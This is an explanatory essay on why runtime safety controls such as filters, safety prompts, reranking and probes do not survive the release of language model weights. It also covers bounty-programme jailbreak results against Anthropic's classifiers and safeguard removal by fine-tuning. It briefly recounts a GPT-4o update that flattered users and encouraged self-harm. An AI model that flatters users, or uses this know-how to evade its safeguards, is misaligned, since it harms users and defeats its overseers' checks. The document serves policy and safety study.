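# Why runtime safety controls fail once language model weights are released

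## Which safeguards are in the weights and which are in the serving software

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, which produces a long list of numbers called the weights. The weights hold what the model has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report for the Centre for Future Generations). Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model.

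Some developers keep the weights of their models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year and that the gap had been shrinking.

Developers can put safeguards against harmful uses of a model, such as planning a cyberattack, in two places. They can train the model so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, which is a trained-in safeguard and part of the weights. They can also write software around the model that checks requests and answers while people use it, which is a runtime safety control. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them also gets the trained-in safeguards. The runtime controls are separate programs, and a downloader can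 leave them out.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word. Given some text, the weights determine only the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. After "Add two cups of", a model might give "flour" 55 per cent, "sugar" 20 per cent and "water" 10 per cent, with the remaining 15 per cent spread across many thousands of other tokens.

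A single call to the model returns only that table of probabilities. To produce a sentence, separate software picks a token, adds it to the text, and calls the model again on the longer text, repeating until it reaches a stopping point. Hugging Face's guide *Generation with LLMs* calls this loop autoregressive generation.

Whoever runs the generation loop chooses how each token is picked. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Hugging Face's documentation also describes points in the loop where a programmer can insert code that changes the probabilities before the pick or ends the text early. None of this changes the weights.

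A trained-in refusal comes from the weights. Safety training replaces the old weights with new ones, θ′, and *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes the resulting model's answer as y = M(x; θ′), where x is the request. The new weights make a refusal more probable when the request is harmful. The model generates that refusal from next-token probabilities, as it does any other text, so no other program is needed.

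### One request through a served product

When someone types a question into a commercial chat product, the serving software handles it in several steps. Serving software means all the programs around the weights that take a request, sample the text and return an answer. The order of the steps varies a little between companies.

The serving software usually places a system prompt, written by the developer, before the user's question. The part with instructions about harmful requests is the safety prompt. Its text sits in the software, but the model's tendency to follow it comes from training and so lies in the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an idea of how much the prompt adds. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then through its consumer app with the prompt in place, leaving its other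 production safeguards off both times. The share of harmless responses rose from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, which cut failures from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 210. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. With the prompt, refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly, from zero to 0.34 per cent.

The next safeguard is the input filter, typically a classifier, which is a separate model trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Its classifiers grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level scale, and a prompt above the configured level gets an error message instead of an answer. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. When it launched Fable 5 in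 June 2026, Anthropic said that flagged requests, mostly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user is notified. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Both companies' filters have their own weights, separate from those of the main model.

If the request passes, the sampling loop runs, and a developer can add safeguards there too. With reranking, the software samples several answers and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. With guided decoding, a scorer shifts the probabilities at each token. Both methods steer a frozen base model, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) puts it, so both belong to the serving software.

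Probes are the hardest safeguards to place because they take their signal from inside the model and so can look like part of it. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards begin with a probe that screens the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its probabilities, and passes suspicious traffic to a classifier. But a probe is a runtime control like the rest, because the weights produce the same activations whether or not anything measures them.

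The output filter checks the model's answer. Microsoft runs the same classifiers on the finished text, or on each segment as it goes out, and cuts the answer off where they flag something. Users can occasionally watch this happen. The position paper *Position* (2026), which warns that censors can also use alignment tools, recounts how Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably the weights produced the criticism, and a separate filter flagged it and substituted the refusal.

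The last safeguard is logging, which doesn't change any single answer but lets the company find abusers and block them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's approach as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats; of these, only the trained refusals are in the weights.

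### Why the wrapper never runs

According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error note. Microsoft can choose whether to let the request through or block it because the model does not need the filter to answer.

The general argument is short. Write M(x; θ) for the text that a sampling loop produces from request x with weights θ. Let s be the safety prompt, I the input filter and O the output filter. A served product then computes

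answer(x) = O(M(s + x; θ)) if I lets x through, and a refusal or a fallback otherwise.

1. Each runtime control is a function, or a piece of text, wrapped around M. None of them is in θ.
2. The weights do not depend on the wrapper. Delete s, I and O, and every number in θ stays as it was.
3. A weight holder, meaning anyone who has a copy of the weights and runs the model on hardware they control, can compute M(x; θ) directly, with any sampling loop they like.
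4. The wrapper therefore never runs, and the weight holder has had nothing to break.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. Someone jailbreaking a served product has to beat its filter, so a better filter makes the work harder. But someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so a filter that stops 99 harmful requests in 100 gives no more protection than one that stops 50.

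People who work on open-weight risk treat it as settled that users can disable safeguards in the serving software. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call filters valuable to release alongside open weights but "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". Partly for this reason, they leave output filters off their list of 16 open technical problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides safeguards into model-based ones, which are hard to separate from the model, and scaffolding-based ones, which a user can "trivially" switch off.

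Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provide something close to a controlled experiment, because they have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone but limits Mythos to vetted customers. Anthropic's ExploitBench test measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across the company's cybersecurity tests and sent the requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so Anthropic judged Fable's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and did not report separate results. On these tasks, the entire difference between the two products comes from the serving software. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the current versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable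 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It has not published the weights of either model. If it did, anyone who downloaded them would get whatever refusals Anthropic had trained in, but not Fable's classifiers.

### Omission and tampering

Someone who runs a released model without the developer's filter still has weights identical to the developer's copy. Tampering means changing the weights or the internal activations after release, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of data. Casper and colleagues treat the two as separate difficulties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists the removal of protective code separately from fine-tuning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that models that screen inputs and outputs remain useful in deployment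 but cannot prevent changes to the weights.

Leaving out a safeguard in the serving software takes no more skill than running the model, and the developer has no way to make it harder. Removing a safeguard from the weights takes some work, and a developer can try to increase that amount, which is called the model's tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues do not expect absolute protection, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make tampering onerous.

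Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers have also undermined safeguards without access to the weights, through services that let customers fine-tune a model hosted on the developer's servers. In these services, the developer can still inspect the training data and filter the altered model's output, and the customer cannot remove those filters.

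Most people who use open-weight models will probably never remove the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many lack the skill or the incentive to do so. The UK AI Security Institute sees a use for filters that ship with open weights, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and other companies can build them into products. *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* reports that Microsoft has turned its filter into a standalone service that customers can apply to open-source models. A person using an open-weight model inside an app may well be talking to it through a filter. These filters do protect people, but they cover the users least likely to do deliberate damage. Skill is also less of a barrier than it seems, because one person can remove the safeguards for many others. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight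 text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

### Who can change the serving software

For any deployed model, the fate of its runtime controls turns on who can change the software that runs it.

When a model is available only through an API, an interface for other programs, the developer runs the serving software. Users send requests to the developer's servers and get back whatever that software returns. This is also true for vetted Mythos customers, because Anthropic itself relaxes the safeguards for them.

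In an on-device deployment, the weights sit on the user's phone or computer, inside software that the vendor controls. The filter runs on hardware owned by the person it is meant to restrain, so the vendor controls the filter only as long as the device keeps that person out of the software.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its serving software. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

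A developer that serves a model itself can later release the weights, but it can't undo the release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

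## Reranking, guided decoding and safety prompts: a worked example

Reranking, guided decoding and safety prompts change which text the sampling loop produces, while a filter blocks text later. These three methods can make a service far safer than the model inside it, so a developer who tests only the service may learn very little about the model that people will download.

Below, p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers request x with text y under ordinary sampling with no controls added. Each control replaces p with a different distribution, and each has a setting that leaves p unchanged.

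### Best-of-n reranking

Best-of-n is the simplest form of reranking. The software generates n separate answers to the same request and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers usually train the reward model on human judgements of which answer is better.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting distribution exactly. Let F(y) be the probability that one random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n answers do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two answers have the same score, then

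pₙ(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

With n = 1 this is p(y|x), the original model. Their simplest example is a model that gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if every draw is bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Ten draws reduce that probability from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

### Guided decoding and safety prompts

Guided decoding changes the odds at each token instead of choosing between finished answers. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate scorer that reads an unfinished answer and estimates V, the average reward the answer would earn if the original model wrote the rest. At every step the software samples from

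p′(token) ∝ p(token) · exp(λV),

where V is the score of the text with that token added, λ sets the strength, and ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model that has just read a harmful request gives 60 per cent to a token that begins a helpful answer and 40 per cent to one that begins a refusal, and the scorer rates these 0 and 1. With λ = 3, the refusal's weight goes up about twentyfold and the chance of the helpful opening drops to 7 per cent. With λ = 0 every multiplier is 1, and the 60 per cent comes back.

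Mudgal and colleagues could even attach a scorer to a model it had never seen in training and still get the benefit.

A safety prompt s takes less compute than reranking or guided decoding. With s in front of the request x, the answer comes from p(y|s,x), which is p(y|x) if s is empty. *PREADD* (2023) treats a prompt as a kind of guided decoding. Adding s changes the log-probability of each next token by an amount d, and software can multiply d to strengthen the prompt's effect. But d comes from the model's own weights, while V comes from an outside scorer.

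Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Because a refusal rate combines how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones with how readily it refuses anything, they measured the two separately. The ability to tell requests apart depended mostly on the model, while the prompts mainly changed how readily it refused. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, and clearer wording raised refusals without reliably making them more accurate. The result is firmer for the ten open-weight models, because they tested the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. If these findings are right, someone with the weights who drops the safety prompt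 removes some of the model's caution but leaves most of its ability to recognise a harmful request.

The safety prompt is easy to drop. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Mistral's official code turned its safety prompt on with a single true-or-false argument, and the MPT chat models used a default safety prompt unless the user supplied another one.

### Two designs, served and released

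Suppose two developers each have a model and want it to give few harmful answers. Assume for now that the sampled answers are independent, that every harmful request is equally likely to get a harmful answer, and that the ranker always picks a harmless answer if there is one.

The developer of design A does little safety training. Its model gives a harmful answer to 60 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer serves it with n = 16. A user gets a harmful answer only if all 16 draws are harmful:

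0.6¹⁶ ≈ 0.00028, or about 0.03 per cent.

The developer of design B trains the model until only 5 per cent of its answers to such requests are harmful, and serves it with n = 2:

0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

As a service, A gives about one-ninth as many harmful answers as B, so anyone comparing their safety through the APIs would choose A. Then both developers publish their weights. People who download them sample one answer per prompt, with no ranker, so A now gives harmful answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for B, a twelvefold difference.

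Now let the ranker make mistakes. Say that on 2 per cent of requests its scores are pure noise, so the software in effect returns one of the answers at random:

A: 0.98 × 0.00028 + 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 per cent

B: 0.98 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35 per cent

A is now worse than B even as a service. Nearly all of its harmful answers come from requests on which the ranker failed, and drawing more samples does not help with those. With n = 1,000, its rate of harmful answers would still be 1.2 per cent. The two services have the same rate when the ranker fails on about one request in 250.

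Assuming that the ranker's errors are random is also fairly optimistic. A ranker with a systematic blind spot might score the harmful answer highest on those 2 per cent of requests. It would then select a harmful answer whenever at least one of the n draws was harmful, so extra draws would make things worse. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, warn that larger n can amplify errors in the scoring. They propose choosing n by a cautious estimate of the improvement over the original model, so that reranking doesn't do harm.

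| Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Served, perfect ranker | 0.03% (n = 16) | 0.25% (n = 2) |
| Served, ranker picks at random on 2% of requests | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| Served, ranker prefers harmful answers on 2% of requests | 2.0% | 0.44% |
| Released weights, one draw, no ranker | 60% | 5% |

The assumption that all requests are alike makes A look safer than it is, too. Its 60 per cent is an average, and the model could be giving a harmful answer every time to one request in ten. All sixteen draws for such a request would then be harmful, so the service would fail at least 10 per cent of the time even with a perfect ranker. B has the same problem on a smaller scale. A perfect ranker never does worse than a single draw, so B's failures cannot exceed 5 per cent, however they cluster.

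### How far the service is from the weights

Researchers usually measure the gap between a reranked service and its underlying model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the service might give, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the service makes it than the model alone does, and average this over the service's answers. Zero means the two are identical. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n

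divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0 for n = 1, about 0.19 for n = 2 and about 1.84 for n = 16. The formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers used it as the exact value. In the example with one good and one bad answer, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. For design A, with a ranker that only separates harmful from harmless and otherwise picks at random, the divergence is about 0.91, half the upper bound.

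Keeping this divergence low is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, and it seems a good guide to those, but it would be a bad guide to what happens on release. A divergence of 0.91 looks modest, yet design A's released weights give harmful answers about 2,100 times as often as the service does. The divergence is an average over the service's answers, which are hardly ever harmful, so it is almost unaffected by the text that reranking was meant to suppress.

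### Training the controls into the weights

Developers can use a good ranker to train the weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chat model on a reward model's scores, aims for high reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. Guided decoding makes the same kind of adjustment one token at a time.

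Best-of-n also fits this pattern. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is the exact solution for one particular reward, which depends only on how an answer ranks among the model's own answers, with β = 1/(n − 1). So a developer can aim at the same distribution either by running extra software on every request or by changing the weights once.

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, takes the second approach, training a model until a single draw behaves like the best of n draws. With a large n, training would take a lot of computation and be unstable, so Sessa and colleagues use the fact that the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four. Their algorithm repeatedly trains the model towards the best of two draws from a slowly updated copy of itself. If the training were perfect, four rounds would take design A's weights from 60 per cent harmful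 answers to 36, then 13, then 1.7 and finally 0.03. Design A would then be as safe after release as it was in service, at least until someone tampered with it, but real training achieves only part of this reduction.

Google DeepMind has released models trained this way. Sessa and colleagues say the company used BOND for the open-weight Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, and that the 7-billion-weight Gemma 1.1 beat a comparable Mistral model on safety and following instructions. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 used an improved version of BOND.

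Developers who replace reranking with training are probably motivated more by computing costs and delay than by safety. Best-of-n multiplies the computing bill by roughly n, and the software can't show the user anything until it has finished and scored every candidate. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this delay as the reason reranking would not work in a live voice service. Its system instead trains the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. This kind of training may make the weights themselves safer, even if the developer never planned to release them.

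Context distillation is the equivalent for prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta had the model answer adversarial requests with a safety prompt in front, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the prompt removed. Meta used a safety reward model to decide whether to use each distilled answer. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* points out that Meta still ran the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt. Those results therefore measure the model with the prompt, not the weights alone.

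The newer methods train the model on text it writes itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student model answers a request without the prompt. A teacher model, given the prompt, then computes the probabilities it would have assigned at each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On a task of classifying hateful text, a small Llama model got 30.7 per cent right with no prompt and 69.5 per cent with an optimised safety prompt. After the researchers trained the model to reproduce the prompt's effect, it got 83.1 per cent right without the prompt. An older form of context distillation did just as well on that model (83.3 per cent) but worse on the two others they tried. The trained model did better than the prompted model it had learned to imitate, but the task tested classification,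 so the result gives no evidence about refusals.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly for refusals, using a frozen copy of the model as its own teacher. The teacher sees an instruction that favours refusal when the request is harmful and one that favours helping when it is harmless, while the student sees neither. The researchers tried 30 candidate instructions and kept the one that most often turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. A teacher with a safety prompt differed most from the original model in the first ten tokens of the answer, where a model begins to comply or refuse, and the gap shrank after about the thirtieth token.

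With no safety prompt at test time, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fell from 27.3 to 1.9 per cent, averaged over three benchmarks. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8 to 6.2 per cent. The average reasoning score rose from 84.0 to 86.6 because of the coding tests; the mathematics and science scores fell slightly. For the smallest model trained, with 0.6 billion weights, the share of harmful answers fell from 65.9 to 15.4 per cent.

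Much of the gain on the larger model does not depend on Fu and colleagues' method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a simpler procedure in which the model writes its own training examples while instructed to refuse. When they reproduced this procedure on Qwen3-8B, 1.1 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, and it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

### What distillation keeps and loses

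A distilled model keeps the controlled model's typical behaviour without needing the control. Distillation can also remove the control's side effects. *SafeSteer* (2026) distils a teacher steered so heavily towards refusal that it refuses nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to refuse harmful requests without picking up this over-refusal.

Distillation removes the check on each answer. A reranker scores the candidate answers to each request, however unusual the request is. The distilled model learns what the ranker's choices had in common during training, but this may not extend to requests unlike the training ones. Fu and colleagues' results show this limit. When an automated attacker kept rewriting its prompts in response to failures, it still got harmful answers from the trained Qwen3-8B on 15.7 per cent of the 159 behaviours tested, down from 39 per cent.

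Distillation can also copy the ranker's mistakes. Sessa and colleagues note that if n is too large, the model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. A developer running the model as a service can raise n, change λ or replace a faulty scorer within hours, but changing distilled weights requires more training, and copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are.

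A developer that serves its model can distill the ranker and also rerank the distilled model's answers, which is roughly Design B. After a release, the weight holder chooses the sampling method, and Beirami and colleagues mention that researchers have also used best-of-n against a model's safeguards.

### Watermarks applied during sampling

The same reasoning applies to watermarks, although they have nothing to do with refusal. A watermark is a statistical signal in generated text that lets a detector tell that a particular model wrote it. In the most common kind, the software shifts the token probabilities slightly at each step, which is guided decoding with a different aim. Casper and colleagues point out that such watermarks depend on special decoding, which users of open weights can disable.

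Researchers have therefore tried to move the watermark into the weights. The options are much like those for safety controls. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes methods that train a model to reproduce the output of a watermarked teacher, which is distillation again. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each token. *MarkTune* (2025) improves on an earlier scheme that adds a secret pattern of noise to some of the weights. Its watermark is nearly as detectable as those applied during sampling, and it preserves the quality of the text.

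A watermark of this kind remains when someone with the weights runs the model with ordinary sampling. It may not survive changes to the model, though, and people routinely compress, merge and fine-tune the models they download. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) makes survival through such changes the test of a useful watermark. Bakshi and colleagues report that their watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones for open models, and holds up better when someone paraphrases the text.

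## Constitutional Classifiers: filters on a model its developer serves

A filter may be very hard to get past while the developer runs it, even if anyone with the model's weights could leave it out. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to break the classifiers and has published the results.

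### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of plain-language rules called a constitution. The chemical weapons version forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. It also lists subjects the model should still answer questions about, such as common medications and high-school chemistry. Without that list, the filter blocks too many harmless questions.

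A language model with no safety training then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software enlarges this set by translating the examples, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add attacks generated by another model and many harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

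With these data they fine-tune two language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If pₜ is the estimate after token t, and c is a threshold that the developer sets, the software stops the answer at the first token where

pₜ > c.

A lower c catches more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones. The user has already read whatever came before the cut, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early. The researchers train it to do this by giving every partial answer, from the first word onward, the same label as the full answer.

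A classifier's score has no effect unless the serving software acts on it. During the tests, the output classifier flagged the answers one person received, but a software bug let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, so the person seemed to have beaten the system completely.

### What the testers managed

Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, meaning ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers and could not check them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be little help.

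Their prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through the security company HackerOne they invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automated grader found in it at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers knew the system's architecture, and most could try again after learning which of their answers had passed. The testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying (90 per cent interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the grader required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

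The best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues use that figure to estimate the effect on a long project. If every step needs one detailed answer and an attacker gets it 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. Someone stuck on one step might also find the answer elsewhere.

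The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. For the next version, the researchers wrote a longer list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14 per cent of the attacks, and with the classifiers the system blocked over 95 per cent. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

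Human attackers eventually did better than the generated prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions for five days, but then four people did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but points out that on a live service it could have updated them and investigated users who kept setting them off.

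### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute part of the first version's weakness to its use of separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier never saw the prompt, and some answers look harmless without it. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. But the exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run.

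To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that the model has already produced, so it costs almost nothing. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, they estimate about 377,000 operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score is high, the software also runs a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two:

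z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second check. A false alarm from the probe leads to that check instead of a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging.

Answers that begin innocently make a probe hard to train. A harmful answer and a harmless one can share the same opening, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

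The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic estimates that it increases computation by roughly 1 per cent.

| | Prototype | 2025 version | 2026 successor |
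|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 183 active testers, ten questions | 10,000 generated attacks | 198,000 human attempts, eight questions |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without classifiers | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% flagged |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

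The reduction in computation is the best supported of these gains. One vulnerability is weak evidence of improvement, because at the older design's rate 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic compares the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073 per cent. Most of the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent probably came from resetting the thresholds.

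Even so, getting past these classifiers is slow and tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design, and Claude Opus 4's score on a test of expert-level science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 under one and 49 under the other. Someone who has the weights has no classifier to get past, and so can avoid both the hours of searching for an attack and the loss of ability.

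Sharma and colleagues also measured how much protection the model's trained refusals give without the classifiers, using a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. With both classifiers running, 0.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With trained refusals alone, 14 per cent succeeded, and with neither classifiers nor safety training, 16 per cent did. The last figure is low probably because the testers had distorted their questions to get past the filters, which made the questions less useful.

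### Logs, bans, patches and rollback

A developer that serves its model can also act after a filter has failed. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June. That total covers every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is a poor measure of how many people sought dangerous information. OpenAI (2025) reports disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert influence operations.

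OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling fraud. WhatsApp provided the lead, and OpenAI could investigate because the group was using its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no accounts to investigate or close.

Developers can also repair the filter. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding, and restored access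 on 1 July. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much control a developer has over a served model than of harm prevented.

The same control lets a developer start with a strict filter and loosen it later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for everything else while the company refined the filter. By August it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

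In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update, restoring the previous version, although the update had done well in the company's tests before launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it.

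OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. Based on what it saw, it changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full fix. On Monday it began returning to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a runtime control, and the rollback replaced the weights. Both reached every ChatGPT user because they all used OpenAI's copy of the model.

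*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that many risk-management procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. It argues that the developer of an open-weight model should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because it won't be able to do these things afterwards.

### Keeping the weights secret

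These powers all depend on nobody outside the company having the weights. Someone who stole the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. The stolen copy would keep working even if Anthropic banned the thief's account, retrained its classifiers or stopped offering the model.

Theft may put the weights in fewer hands than a release does, since the thief may keep them private and needs hardware to run them. Everyone else would still use the guarded service. But a developer can test a model as though its safeguards were gone before releasing it, and hold it back if the results are bad. A thief may take a model the developer would never have published, and the developer may not find out.

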